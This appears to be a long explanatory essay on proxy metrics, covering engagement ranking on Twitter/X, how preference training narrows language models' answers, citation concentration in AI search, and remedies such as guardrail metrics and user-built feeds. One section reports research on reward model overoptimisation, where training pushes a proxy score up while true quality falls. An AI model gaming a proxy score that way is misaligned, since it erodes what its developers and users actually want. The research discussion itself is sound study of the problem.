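Here, creators adapted to a proxy that was itself meant to fix an earlier one. The research shows that what people saw and what parties produced both changed. It doesn't show that anyone's feed became narrower, and it is only indirect evidence about satisfaction, because some people may have wanted to see the attacks.

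### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Americans in February 2023 who used Twitter at least a few times a week. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each of these tweets, in random order, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

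Twitter's ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The company's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first, so by that measure they preferred it.

Their answers were less favourable. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the tweets the ranking selected differed from the most recent tweets. A difference of 0.06 is tiny, and one of 0.75 is large.

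| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Author expresses hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Overall, users were slightly more satisfied with the ranked tweets than with the most recent ones, but they were less satisfied with the political tweets the ranking chose. A company that tracked only average satisfaction across all tweets would have seen the small improvement and missed the drop for political tweets. The ranked tweets also made people feel worse about the political side they opposed.

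Milli and colleagues predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, since Twitter tests its rankings to find which ones keep people coming back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

For political tweets, this is evidence of lower satisfaction, with some limits. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They had to give an opinion on every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past, and their answers record immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues note that longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking on users' political polarisation.

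Milli and colleagues found some narrowing of exposure when they ranked tweets by whether the reader wanted to see them, but did not find any under Twitter's own ranking. They sorted each person's 20 or so tweets this way and kept the top ten. The resulting selection was less angry and less partisan. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

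Giving these users more of what they asked for would therefore have narrowed the political range of their feeds. This may be partly because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by engagement. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if there were more of them. When several tweets had the same rating, choosing the less hostile ones rather than choosing at random reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

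### Replies and values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared what the ranking on X, formerly Twitter, favours with what users say they value. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire about the 19 basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from the "For You" feed, which X ranks for each user.

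The researchers used a language model trained on human judgements to identify the values each post expressed. They then estimated which values made a post by a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed. Posts about tradition, security and following rules were more likely to appear, while posts about caring for others and protecting nature were less likely.

Epstein and colleagues compared these results with each person's own priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between people's own values and those in posts by the accounts they followed was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation between people's own values and those the ranking favoured was −0.15.

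Replies may help to explain the difference. The next table compares the two parties.

| Correlation of users' own values with the values in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts that they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts that they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts that they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People tended to like and repost things that fitted their values, but they often replied in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If 1,000 reactions consisted of 68 replies at 27 points each and 932 likes at 1 point each, the replies would be worth 1,836 points, about twice as much as the likes.

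Epstein and colleagues propose that this creates a feedback loop, in which users reply to posts that anger them, the ranking learns from the replies, and more such posts appear. They stress that their findings are consistent with such a loop but do not test for it. The evidence on replies is also limited, because the researchers had 961 reactions by 149 people to posts with known values, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies.

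The paper also appears to compare everyone's values with a single set of estimates of what the ranking favours. If so, the correlations don't show that X learned from any particular person's replies. They could arise because the ranking as a whole favours values that Democrats tend to put near the bottom. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports that Epstein does not know why the parties differ. X may have more right-wing content overall, or Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

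When the researchers repeated the study, the parties differed again, with a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The finding that the ranking works against users' stated values is therefore well supported for Democrats but not for Republicans.

This result concerns the kind of posts people see. It doesn't measure satisfaction, because someone who values caring far more than tradition may still want to know what traditionalists think. It also doesn't show that people see a narrower range of posts. If people follow accounts that share their values, a ranking that favours other values may add variety to their feeds, even if they don't enjoy it.

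*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) suggests that the effect on range depends on the user's politics. Left-leaning users saw 22% more right-leaning content in the For You feed than in the feed of accounts they followed, while right-leaning users saw 25% more right-leaning content and 17% less left-leaning content. The ranking did not significantly change the amount of toxic content for right-leaning users, but it increased it by 80% for left-leaning users, which suggests that a feed can become more varied and less pleasant at the same time.

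None of the studies of Facebook, Twitter and X measured what users could have reached by acting differently, such as what the Democrats on X could have seen if they had stopped replying to posts they disliked. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closest, because it tested a new way for people to change their feeds. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people set how much weight the ranking gave each value. The resulting feeds matched their values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. This shows that posts people would have preferred were available, but not whether people could have reached those posts with the controls they already had.

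### Enjoyment and time well spent

When people's behaviour differs from their survey answers, the survey may be wrong. People may say they want serious journalism because it sounds good, then find it dull. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* tests this possibility by comparing two kinds of recommendation. One was based on predictions of what people actually wanted, and the other on predictions of what they ideally wanted to want.

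People were more likely to choose items that matched their actual wants, and they enjoyed them more, so behaviour was a good guide in this respect. But compared with people who got recommendations for their ideal preferences, they felt afterwards that their time had been less well spent. They also found the recommendations less helpful, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

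Engagement can therefore track enjoyment quite well without reflecting what people think about the service later. A survey that asks only whether someone enjoyed an article has the same weakness. Sessions per user, which Bing adopted, might eventually reveal the difference if people who say they are less inclined to return do stay away. A company that counted clicks in a short test would probably pick the recommendations that people enjoyed more, even though they valued them less.

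## How preference scores narrow the answers of language models

Developers steer chat models with a number much like a relevance score. A chat model starts as a base model, which learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Developers then train it on examples of requests and good replies, a stage called instruction tuning. In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and developers adjust the chat model until the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

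A chat model usually gives one answer, while a search page can list ten results. The range of the model's answers is visible only when someone asks again or when many people ask the same question.

### Why a higher score means fewer likely answers

Developers usually subtract the KL-divergence penalty for leaving the original model from the score, after multiplying it by a penalty weight. Training then has a known optimum:

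new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score ÷ penalty weight)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the distribution that this gives the target. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that:

average score − weight × KL(new, old) = constant − weight × KL(new, target)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The new model therefore does best when it matches the target exactly.

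Suppose someone asks for a metaphor about time, and the original model compares time to a river with probability 0.5, a thief with 0.3 and a weaver with 0.2. The river scores 1 and the other two score 0.5. With a penalty weight of 0.25, the formula multiplies the river's probability by exp(4), or 54.6, and the others by exp(2), or 7.4. The results are 27.3, 2.2 and 1.5, which add to 31. Dividing each by 31 gives the third row of the table. Entropy is in nats, so it uses natural logarithms.

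| Penalty weight | River | Thief | Weaver | Mean score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a model trained this way loses variety because the training succeeds. Small differences in score become exponential differences in probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents collapse, since no answer's probability reaches zero. That is true, but with a penalty weight of 0.05, the thief and the weaver together would turn up only about once in 22,000 requests.

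The thief stays one and a half times as likely as the weaver in every row because the two have the same score. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this kind of training leaves a good but rare answer just as rare relative to an equally good common one, whatever the penalty weight.

### The early experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes a preference score too far. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised against other reward models that imitated it. As the chat model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimisation, in which further gains on the proxy lower the goal. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score follows:

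gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. By this formula, the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it would fall to zero. Gao and his co-authors note that the curves look very similar to those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted features. But because the gold judge was a program, the experiment could not show where real people would have stopped preferring the answers.

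*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

Preference training can reduce the variety of a model's answers well before it reduces their quality. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared instruction tuning alone with instruction tuning followed by preference training, in a model with 7 billion parameters. Each version summarised 500 Reddit posts 16 times. Preference training produced better summaries, but the 16 summaries of each post were much more alike in wording and meaning. The versions did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, how often answers contradict one another, or in early tests on general instructions,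 where the answers were longer and the measures probably less suitable.

Kirk and colleagues also tried a higher penalty weight, which according to the formula should have kept the model closer to its original version. Instead, both quality and variety fell, so training does not always reach the theoretical optimum.

### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then used a program to turn each answer into a vector and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.

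In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases. Switching to another company's model may therefore give a user a less independent second opinion than it seems to.

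Many of those models are now out of date, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found an average similarity of 0.805 within 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They dispute what such a figure means, because Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their reference point, and those have a similarity of only about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that, because they share a topic and a format.

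Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all the pairs in the original study, 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity thus comes from answering the same request, but a substantial part does not.

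The metaphors themselves support a similar conclusion. Jiang and colleagues said the answers about time formed two groups, rivers and weavers. Of the newer models' answers, 80.5% contained a river and 13.6% a weaver. The rest of the variety came from dozens of other comparisons, much of it in answers that listed several metaphors. Among answers that used only one, 85% used the river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

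People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that makes the comparison may only be imitating them. To find out, researchers need human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares teaching materials, such as maths problems and feedback, written by models and by people. Even with prompts that asked for variety, the output of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash was 66% more repetitive in wording than the human material, and 27% more similar by a vector measure. The human comparison makes this better evidence of narrowing than the river example, though it covers only teaching materials.

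### Raters' taste for typical text

In the formula, equally good answers keep their relative probabilities. But raters may prefer the more familiar one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this preference in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight of this probability in the ratings was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where 0 would mean no effect.

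If the score is true quality plus typicality weight × log(old probability), the optimum becomes:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + typicality weight ÷ penalty weight) × exp(true quality ÷ penalty weight)

Suppose the river, the thief and the weaver are equally good, the typicality weight is 0.5 and the penalty weight is 0.25. The exponent is then 3. Cubing their original shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The river's share rises from 50% to 78% although it is no better than the others. A reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would have the same effect.

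The estimates from the rating data can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. Equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for better writing.

Instruction tuning can also narrow a model's answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers were already very similar after this stage, before any preference training. They then tuned a base model on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor. None of the examples concerned time or used the comparisons they were tracking, but the model still settled on a favourite metaphor for most topics, such as a river for time.

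Adding one example that began "Time is a sandwich" had no effect, and 48% of the answers still used the river metaphor. Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning can reveal and amplify a preference from the base model but cannot introduce one. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the model did start using the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of the example.

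Zhang and colleagues' results for Tulu, an open model with 70 billion parameters, show roughly how much each training stage reduced variety. On a scale where 100% means completely dissimilar poems, variety was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Instruction tuning accounted for about 70% of the total fall, and preference training then roughly halved the variety that was left.

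How much variety each training stage removes depends on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced several versions of another open model, Olmo 3. A version trained on worked reasoning lost most of its variety in meaning during the stage that corresponds to instruction tuning, while preference training had a larger effect on a version trained on a broad mix of data.

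The problem doesn't seem to go away in larger models. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that when models write about climate change, base models cover the widest range of topics, and larger tuned models tended to be narrower than smaller ones. A model specialised in climate kept more of its range. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, by Springer, Advani and colleagues, also found that the narrowing increases with model size.

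### When one answer is best

Less variety isn't always a loss. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a sum 60% of the time and various wrong answers otherwise. Training it to be right every time reduces the entropy of its answers to zero and harms nobody. A developer might add that if one answer really is the best, the model should give only that answer.

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate the loss of wrong answers from real narrowing among correct ones. Both contributed to the lost variety, in proportions that depended on the task. The reasoning version of Olmo lost more variety overall than the standard chat version but kept more among its correct answers, so judging the two models by total loss would have ranked them the wrong way round.

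In other cases no single answer is best. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when every option should have been equally likely, tuned models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls.

Many requests fall between these extremes because people want different things. Suppose 60% of raters prefer poems that rhyme and 40% prefer free verse. Under the standard model of preferences, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose one answer over the other, here ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. If the original model wrote each kind half the time and the penalty weight is 0.25, the new model will write rhyming poems 84% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the figure is 98%, so the 40% who prefer free verse will rarely get it, even though the reward model correctly reflects what most people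 prefer.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers. They found that reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating when raters disagreed with one another or when the answers were of similar quality. Part of that drop is probably statistical, since correlations tend to shrink when the items being compared differ less.

Narrower answers are worse for people whose tastes differ from the model's usual answer and for anyone who asks for ten ideas and gets ten versions of the same one, though not for someone who wants one metaphor and likes rivers. They are also worse for readers if thousands of writers use the same model.

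### How much variety comes back

Different instructions can recover part of the lost variety without retraining. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers together with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those requested one at a time. On the Tulu model after preference training, it preserved about two thirds of the base model's variety, while ordinary requests preserved 24%.

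Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for probabilities. Human judges rated how much the two jokes in a pair differed, on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes that the model wrote one at a time scored 1.83, those from a plain list of five scored 2.93, and those from a list with probabilities scored 3.01. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on questions with many correct answers, asking for probabilities did no better overall than asking the model to list all the answers.

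Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five increased the measured variety. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

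In the study of teaching materials, asking for variety reduced repetition in wording by 34% and similarity on the vector measure by 28%, but a gap with human work remained. For maths problems, between a quarter and a half of the improvement in wording disappeared when the researchers masked parts of the text, so some of that improvement was superficial.

These experiments show that many of the missing answers are reachable, in the sense used for recommenders, because a differently worded request produces them. Most users won't know which words to use, but a company could add the instructions itself, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest.

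GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the training by raising the scores of good answers that the original model rarely gave. If the river, the thief and the weaver all score 1 and the penalty weight is 0.25, adding 0.13 to the thief's score and 0.23 to the weaver's makes all three equally likely. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the method increased variety with no loss of quality. It uses the score to identify good answers, so it cannot help a good answer that the reward model scores too low.

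*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. Some models are more varied than the human data they should match and others are less varied, and fine-tuning can bring both kinds closer to the variety in that data.

Changing how models are trained can also improve their variety scores more than their answers. In the teaching study, a form of preference training raised the variety scores of small models more than prompting did, but only 76% of one model's maths problems were solvable after that training. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still became less varied in models whose training was meant to preserve diversity.

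### Which sources AI search cites

Google now places an AI-written overview above its ranked links by default. Users can remove the overview by adding "-AI" to a query, but people who stop at the overview see only the sources it cites.

*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared AI and traditional search using 2.8 million results from 2024 and 2025. The AI answers were less varied in every category of information. They also linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to little-known ones. By contrast, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI products were less likely than its ranked results to retrieve popular sites or those of universities and governments. Whether AI search favors popular sites may therefore depend on the system and the queries. Citing fewer popular sites doesn't guarantee a wider range, because an engine could keep citing the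 same few obscure ones.

The concentration of citations differs a good deal between companies. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the 25 most cited websites received 16% of the citations from Microsoft's Copilot, but between 28% and 32% of those from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Baidu's overviews drew on fewer websites than Google's Chinese overviews and relied more heavily on the top few. According to the paper, an overview with many references does not necessarily have a broad range of sources.

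Different models often write similar answers but tend to cite different pages. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found sharp differences between systems across 11,000 real queries. In *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), four AI search engines together cited an average of 43.4 pages per question, while the broadest single engine cited 18.8. The comparison covered only ten questions, but it suggests that someone who consults a second engine will see many new sources. The benefit may be smaller for obscure subjects. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI engines relied on a concentrated set of shared sources for niche products.

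None of these studies traces the choice of sources to preference training. An AI search engine first retrieves pages and then writes an answer from some of them, so either step could narrow the set of citations.

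## How to detect and limit the loss

A company usually tests a change to its ranking by checking whether a main metric goes up. To detect what the change makes worse, it also needs guardrail metrics. If these worsen, the company rejects the change, even when the main metric improves. The data scientist Schultzberg writes in *When Proxy Metrics Break* that Spotify rarely launches a feature because of a single number, and also checks that the guardrails have stayed within acceptable bounds.

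### Guardrail metrics

Suppose a film service tests two new versions of its ranking. It will reject any version that lowers the genre entropy of a user's page, or the share of films she can reach, by more than 5%. To estimate that share, engineers pick users and films at random and calculate whether each user could get each film onto her page by changing at most ten ratings.

| | Current ranking | Version A | Version B |
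|---|---|---|---|
| Films started per visit | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Genre entropy of the page | 1.85 | 1.26 | 1.84 |
| Films a user can reach | 30% | 29% | 18% |

Both versions pass on the main metric. Version A gives 70% of the page to the user's favourite genre, up from 40%, so it fails the range check. Version B passes the range check because it keeps the mix of genres, but it draws each genre from a small set of highly rated films. It fails only the reachability check, because users can no longer reach 40% of the films they could reach before.

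A guardrail should require evidence that any loss is small, not just the absence of a statistically significant loss. If a test estimates that entropy fell by 2%, with a margin of error of 6 points either way, the drop is not statistically significant, but the true drop could be as large as 8%. The service should therefore approve the change only if the whole confidence interval is above −5%.

Small losses can also add up. If 20 successive changes each lower entropy by 2%, together they reduce it by about a third. Every change can still pass if engineers compare each version only with the previous one, because they will never see a large drop.

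### Holdout groups and surveys

A holdout group is a random set of users who stay on an old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. Schultzberg says Spotify often releases a change to 90% of users after an A/B test and leaves the other 10% on the old version for several weeks. Spotify can then compare how many people in each group are still using the service after, say, six weeks. To detect losses that build up over 20 changes, a holdout group would have to stay on the version that came before all 20.

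As with A/B tests, creators who adapt to a new ranking change the content available to both groups, so a holdout probably understates the harm. If the old ranking keeps retraining on everyone's clicks, clicks made under the new ranking also influence it.

Surveys can measure things that behaviour doesn't reveal. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) note that some platforms ask users whether a post was worth their time, or how they feel about the service as a whole. The platforms then train models to predict the answers for posts that nobody has rated. These predictions are also proxies, so a ranking that optimises them can favour posts whose predicted ratings are too high, as can happen with predicted clicks.

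Ordinary satisfaction questions are also poor at detecting lost options, since a user can't complain about a documentary she has never heard of. A more useful question would be whether she recently tried to change her recommendations and, if so, whether it worked.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Companies use proxies partly because the results they care about arrive slowly. Spotify's long-term goal is often to retain users, and a team can run a dozen experiments in the time it takes to measure retention once. Schultzberg uses liked songs as an example of a faster signal. He has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% and later find that the long-term metric had barely moved. He gives no data for these cases, and the article appears on the website of an experimentation product that Spotify sells. Still, the causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe would produce this pattern.

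One way to avoid a bad proxy is to check which early signals predicted the long-term effects of finished experiments.

| Change | Likes | Songs replayed a week later | Retention at six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recommendations | +4% | +3% | +0.5% |
| Larger like button | +20% | 0% | 0% |
| Faster search | +1% | +1% | +0.3% |
| More advertisements | −2% | −2% | −0.3% |

The service needs to know whether changes that raise likes also raise retention. Comparing users doesn't show this, because enthusiasts may well both like more songs and stay longer. Across these four experiments, the correlation between the effect on likes and the effect on retention is almost exactly zero. For replays it is 0.98, so replays would have been the better proxy.

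Without the experiment on the like button, the correlation for likes would have been 0.96. Past experiments can make a proxy look safe because nobody has yet tried to inflate it. A team that adopts replays as its proxy should expect someone to propose playing old favourites automatically, which would raise replays without improving the music.

Chance can also make a proxy look better than it is. If one group in an experiment happens to contain more enthusiasts, that group will have more replays and higher retention, even if the change did nothing. To avoid this, analysts can measure the effect on replays in one random half of the users and the effect on retention in the other half. They also need many more than four experiments.

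According to Schultzberg, a team could safely optimise a proxy directly if essentially all of a change's effect on retention passed through the proxy, and if that relationship held across contexts and sizes of change. Both conditions are hard to verify. Likes might help retention only up to a point, and if a flashing button prompted people to like more songs, the resulting libraries might drive them away. He advises designing features for the long-term goal and using the proxy only to check whether they work. This advice is hard to follow in a company that judges teams on quarterly results, because the team may have moved on by the time the retention figures arrive.

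He also recommends using several different proxies, since a trick that raises one will probably not raise them all. Neth agrees that this can help, but points out that a set of proxies can still leave out a feature that nobody can measure.

### Three remedies in theory

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also suggests ways to protect the features that a proxy leaves out. In the earlier example, a recommender has four features whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and quality start at 3 each, diversity and well-being at 6 each, and utility at 18.

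The simplest remedy is to forbid the optimiser to change the features the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the proxy as true utility with those features frozen at their starting values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Holding diversity and well-being fixed uses 72 of the 100 units in the budget. The optimiser can use the remaining 28 to raise revenue and quality to 3.7 each, which brings utility to 19.5. With this remedy, optimisation is guaranteed to do no harm, but it may not reach the best state.

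A guardrail on diversity is a rough version of this rule. It protects only the features someone thought to measure, and it allows small losses.

The second remedy is to change the proxy as priorities shift. It uses a quantity called sensitivity:

sensitivity of a feature = (extra utility from a small increase) ÷ (extra cost of that increase)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that raising a proxy also raises true utility if the proxy contains the features with the highest sensitivities and the state doesn't move too far. A feature's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resources used to increase it. In the recommender, each extra unit of any feature adds 1 to utility and uses resources equal to twice the feature's current level. Sensitivity therefore starts at 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so a proxy made of revenue and quality is a good choice at first. People must recalculate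 the sensitivities and update the proxy before the optimiser leaves the region where raising the proxy also raises true utility.

The proof assumes an efficient optimiser, one that reduces diversity only to gain more of something the proxy includes. If the optimiser might be wasteful, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing.

Even with an efficient optimiser, the guarantee can end early. Suppose the optimiser raises revenue and quality by cutting only diversity. When all three reach 4.6, their sensitivities are equal, and no choice of two features is certain to help. Well-being is still at 6, and utility is 19.9 out of a maximum of 20.

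The third remedy combines the other two. At each step, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive features, and the optimiser holds the rest fixed. In the example, the optimiser could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5.2, and then well-being for quality until both are at 4.7. Two more trades bring all four features to 5, the best state possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always converges to a best state under the model's assumptions, which include smooth functions, diminishing returns and the compactness condition.

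| Method | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proxy, no restriction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Hold unmentioned features fixed | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Update the proxy (one possible route) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6 | 19.9 |
| Combine both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that designers use a proxy because they lack the measurements these remedies require. To update the proxy, the designer must measure any feature that might enter it. To calculate sensitivities, the designer must know how true utility responds to each feature. Holding well-being constant is hard if the designer can't tell whether it has changed. A designer with all this information could optimise true utility directly.

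The objection rules out using the remedies as a procedure, but it applies less to some features than to others. A service can easily measure the genre mix of its pages, and for some models it can calculate reachability. It may leave these out of its main metric because they are inconvenient, not because it can't measure them. Community well-being is much harder to measure.

### Stopping when things get worse

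Neth also considers a rule that requires less information. The designer builds the best proxy available, optimises it until true utility starts to fall, then looks for a better proxy and begins again. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much or which feature is responsible.

The rule does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, because utility might fall from the first step. It also depends on noticing the fall in time. On the route described earlier, where diversity and well-being decline together, if a team stops when the proxy is at 12, utility is 0.5 below its peak. If the complaints arrive only when the proxy is at 14, utility is already 4 below.

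A holdout group, which keeps the old ranking, can help show whether the new ranking caused a drop in satisfaction. If satisfaction with a video site falls during a bitter election campaign, the campaign affects both groups, so a larger drop in the group with the new ranking suggests that the ranking contributed. The company must also be willing to stop using a failing proxy, and Neth notes that there can be legal or institutional reasons to continue.

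### Feeds that users build themselves

Users often know about a problem before the company does, so another approach is to let them correct the ranking. Researchers at Princeton built a tool called Bonsai for Bluesky, a social network that allows outsiders to create feeds. A user describes the feed she wants in ordinary language. A language model suggests accounts, hashtags and other sources, which she can edit. The model also scores posts against her description, and she decides how much the ranking should favour relevant, recent or popular posts.

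Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?*, published in April 2026, reports that 15 people used Bonsai for an average of 12 days. Most enjoyed being able to shape their feeds but found it took considerable effort. They built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to remove or reduce something, such as posts designed to provoke outrage.

El Malki and colleagues had seven people judge a sample of posts from 14 of the feeds. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant to the user's instructions and said 7% should have been excluded. Several users said they discovered things they would not otherwise have seen. One liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the feed would fill up with similar ones, a problem Epstein and colleagues suspect on X.

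Four of the 15 users put in a lot of work and thought it was worthwhile. Five made a few edits and then left their feeds alone. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built a different one. These users were mostly academics and had volunteered to try a new tool, so the general public would probably put in less effort. Because Bonsai required people to rephrase their preferences by hand, a follow-up project at Princeton, *Evaluating Email Digests as an Interface for Intentional Social Media Consumption* (2026), tries to reduce the effort involved.

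Some users also found it uncomfortable to write their preferences down. One said that a personalised feed is always an echo chamber, but that it felt bad to write the rules for one explicitly. User control doesn't necessarily widen the range of what a user sees, and a user who asks for less variety should be able to have it. But control does give her another permitted action, which can enlarge the set of things she can reach.

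### When instructions and behaviour conflict

Bonsai works only on networks that let outsiders build feeds. On other platforms, users depend on the company's own controls. On 13 October 2026, Meta introduced a way for Facebook users to add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, but that it combines these instructions with the signals it already uses, according to *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026).

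That leaves open what happens when the two conflict. Suppose a ranking system predicts a user's interest in disaster videos at 5 and in local news at 4. She asks for fewer disaster videos, so the system subtracts 2 from their score, which puts them below local news at 3. After an earthquake she watches several disaster videos, and her predicted interest in them rises to 6.5. They now score 4.5 after the subtraction, so they return to the top of her feed, although she never withdrew her request. If the system had treated the request as a filter, the videos would have stayed out of her feed whatever she watched.

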